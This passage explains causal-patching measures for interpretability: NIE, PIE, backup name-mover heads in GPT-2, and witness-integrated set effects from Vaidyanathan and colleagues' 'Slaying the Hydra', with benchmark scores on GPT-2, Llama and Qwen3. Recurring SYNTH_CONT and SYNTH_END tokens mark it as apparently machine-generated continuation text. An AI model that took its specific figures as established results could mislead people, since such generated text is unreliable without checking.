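A researcher who can patch the model can find a feature's effect on a given pair of prompts without any of these substitutes. The simplest approach is to report the NIE, PIE and INT together, because a single number would misrepresent a component such as the name mover L9H9, which has a high PIE but a low NIE. The NIE and PIE are exact effects in two different backgrounds. They do not necessarily bound the effect in a third background, such as a prompt that shares only some of the active prompt's features.

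Another approach is to score sets of components. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this with witness-integrated set effects. A witness is a component downstream of the mediators that the experimenter holds at its value from the starting prompt, so that it can't react to the patch. Let M be a set of mediators and N a set of witnesses. The witnessed version of the NIE is

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a*), N(a))

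Suppose a primary head adds 1 to the output, and a backup adds 1 only when the primary head's signal is missing. Patching the primary head to its baseline value of 0 activates the backup, so the output stays at 1 and the NIE is 0. If we hold the backup at its original value of 0 during the patch, the output falls to 0 and the witnessed effect is 1.

Holding witnesses fixed reverses the earlier result for GPT-2's name mover heads. The backup heads as a group had a higher NIE than the primary heads without witnesses (0.74 versus 0.14), but the primary heads score higher when witnesses are held fixed (1.16 versus 0.60). The backup heads' score is still well above zero, which is consistent with the earlier finding that several of them are already active in normal runs.

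Because researchers rarely know which components to hold fixed, the full method averages over many random choices of mediators and witnesses. Testing enough combinations is too slow for a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a score for each attention head, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately.

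Across three models and five tasks, the learned rankings were only slightly better than rankings by single-head NIE. With one fixed setting per model, the learned rankings scored 0.65 on average and single-head NIE scored 0.64, on a scale where 1 means that patching the chosen heads does as much damage as patching every head. After subtracting damage to other tasks, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. Tuning the settings for each task raised the learned rankings' scores to 0.67 before the subtraction and 0.54 after it.

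The fixed settings held no witnesses constant. Holding every eligible witness constant made the rankings worse on all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it made the chosen heads more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. Training on sets of decreasing size improved all three measures in every model compared with training on single heads. So although the reversal in GPT-2 clearly shows how a backup can hide a primary head, holding witnesses constant is not a generally better way to find circuits.

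A witnessed score also differs from the effect of the exposure through M, because holding a downstream component fixed blocks every route from M that passes through it. The induction head L5H5 works partly through the later head L8H6, so its score omits that part of its influence when L8H6 is a witness. For a fixed set of witnesses, the score is still a path-specific effect, covering the routes from M that avoid the witnesses. But each random set blocks different routes, so an average over random sets does not correspond to any particular path, and it depends on the rule for drawing the sets.

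The same problem affects scores for individual heads. One such score is the average effect of the sampled sets that contain the head, minus the average for sets of the same size that do not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that a head with no causal role need not score zero, and they use the scores only to rank heads. A high rank makes a head worth testing, but to measure how much of the exposure's effect runs through it along a particular route, a researcher still has to use path patching and state which background the other routes were in.
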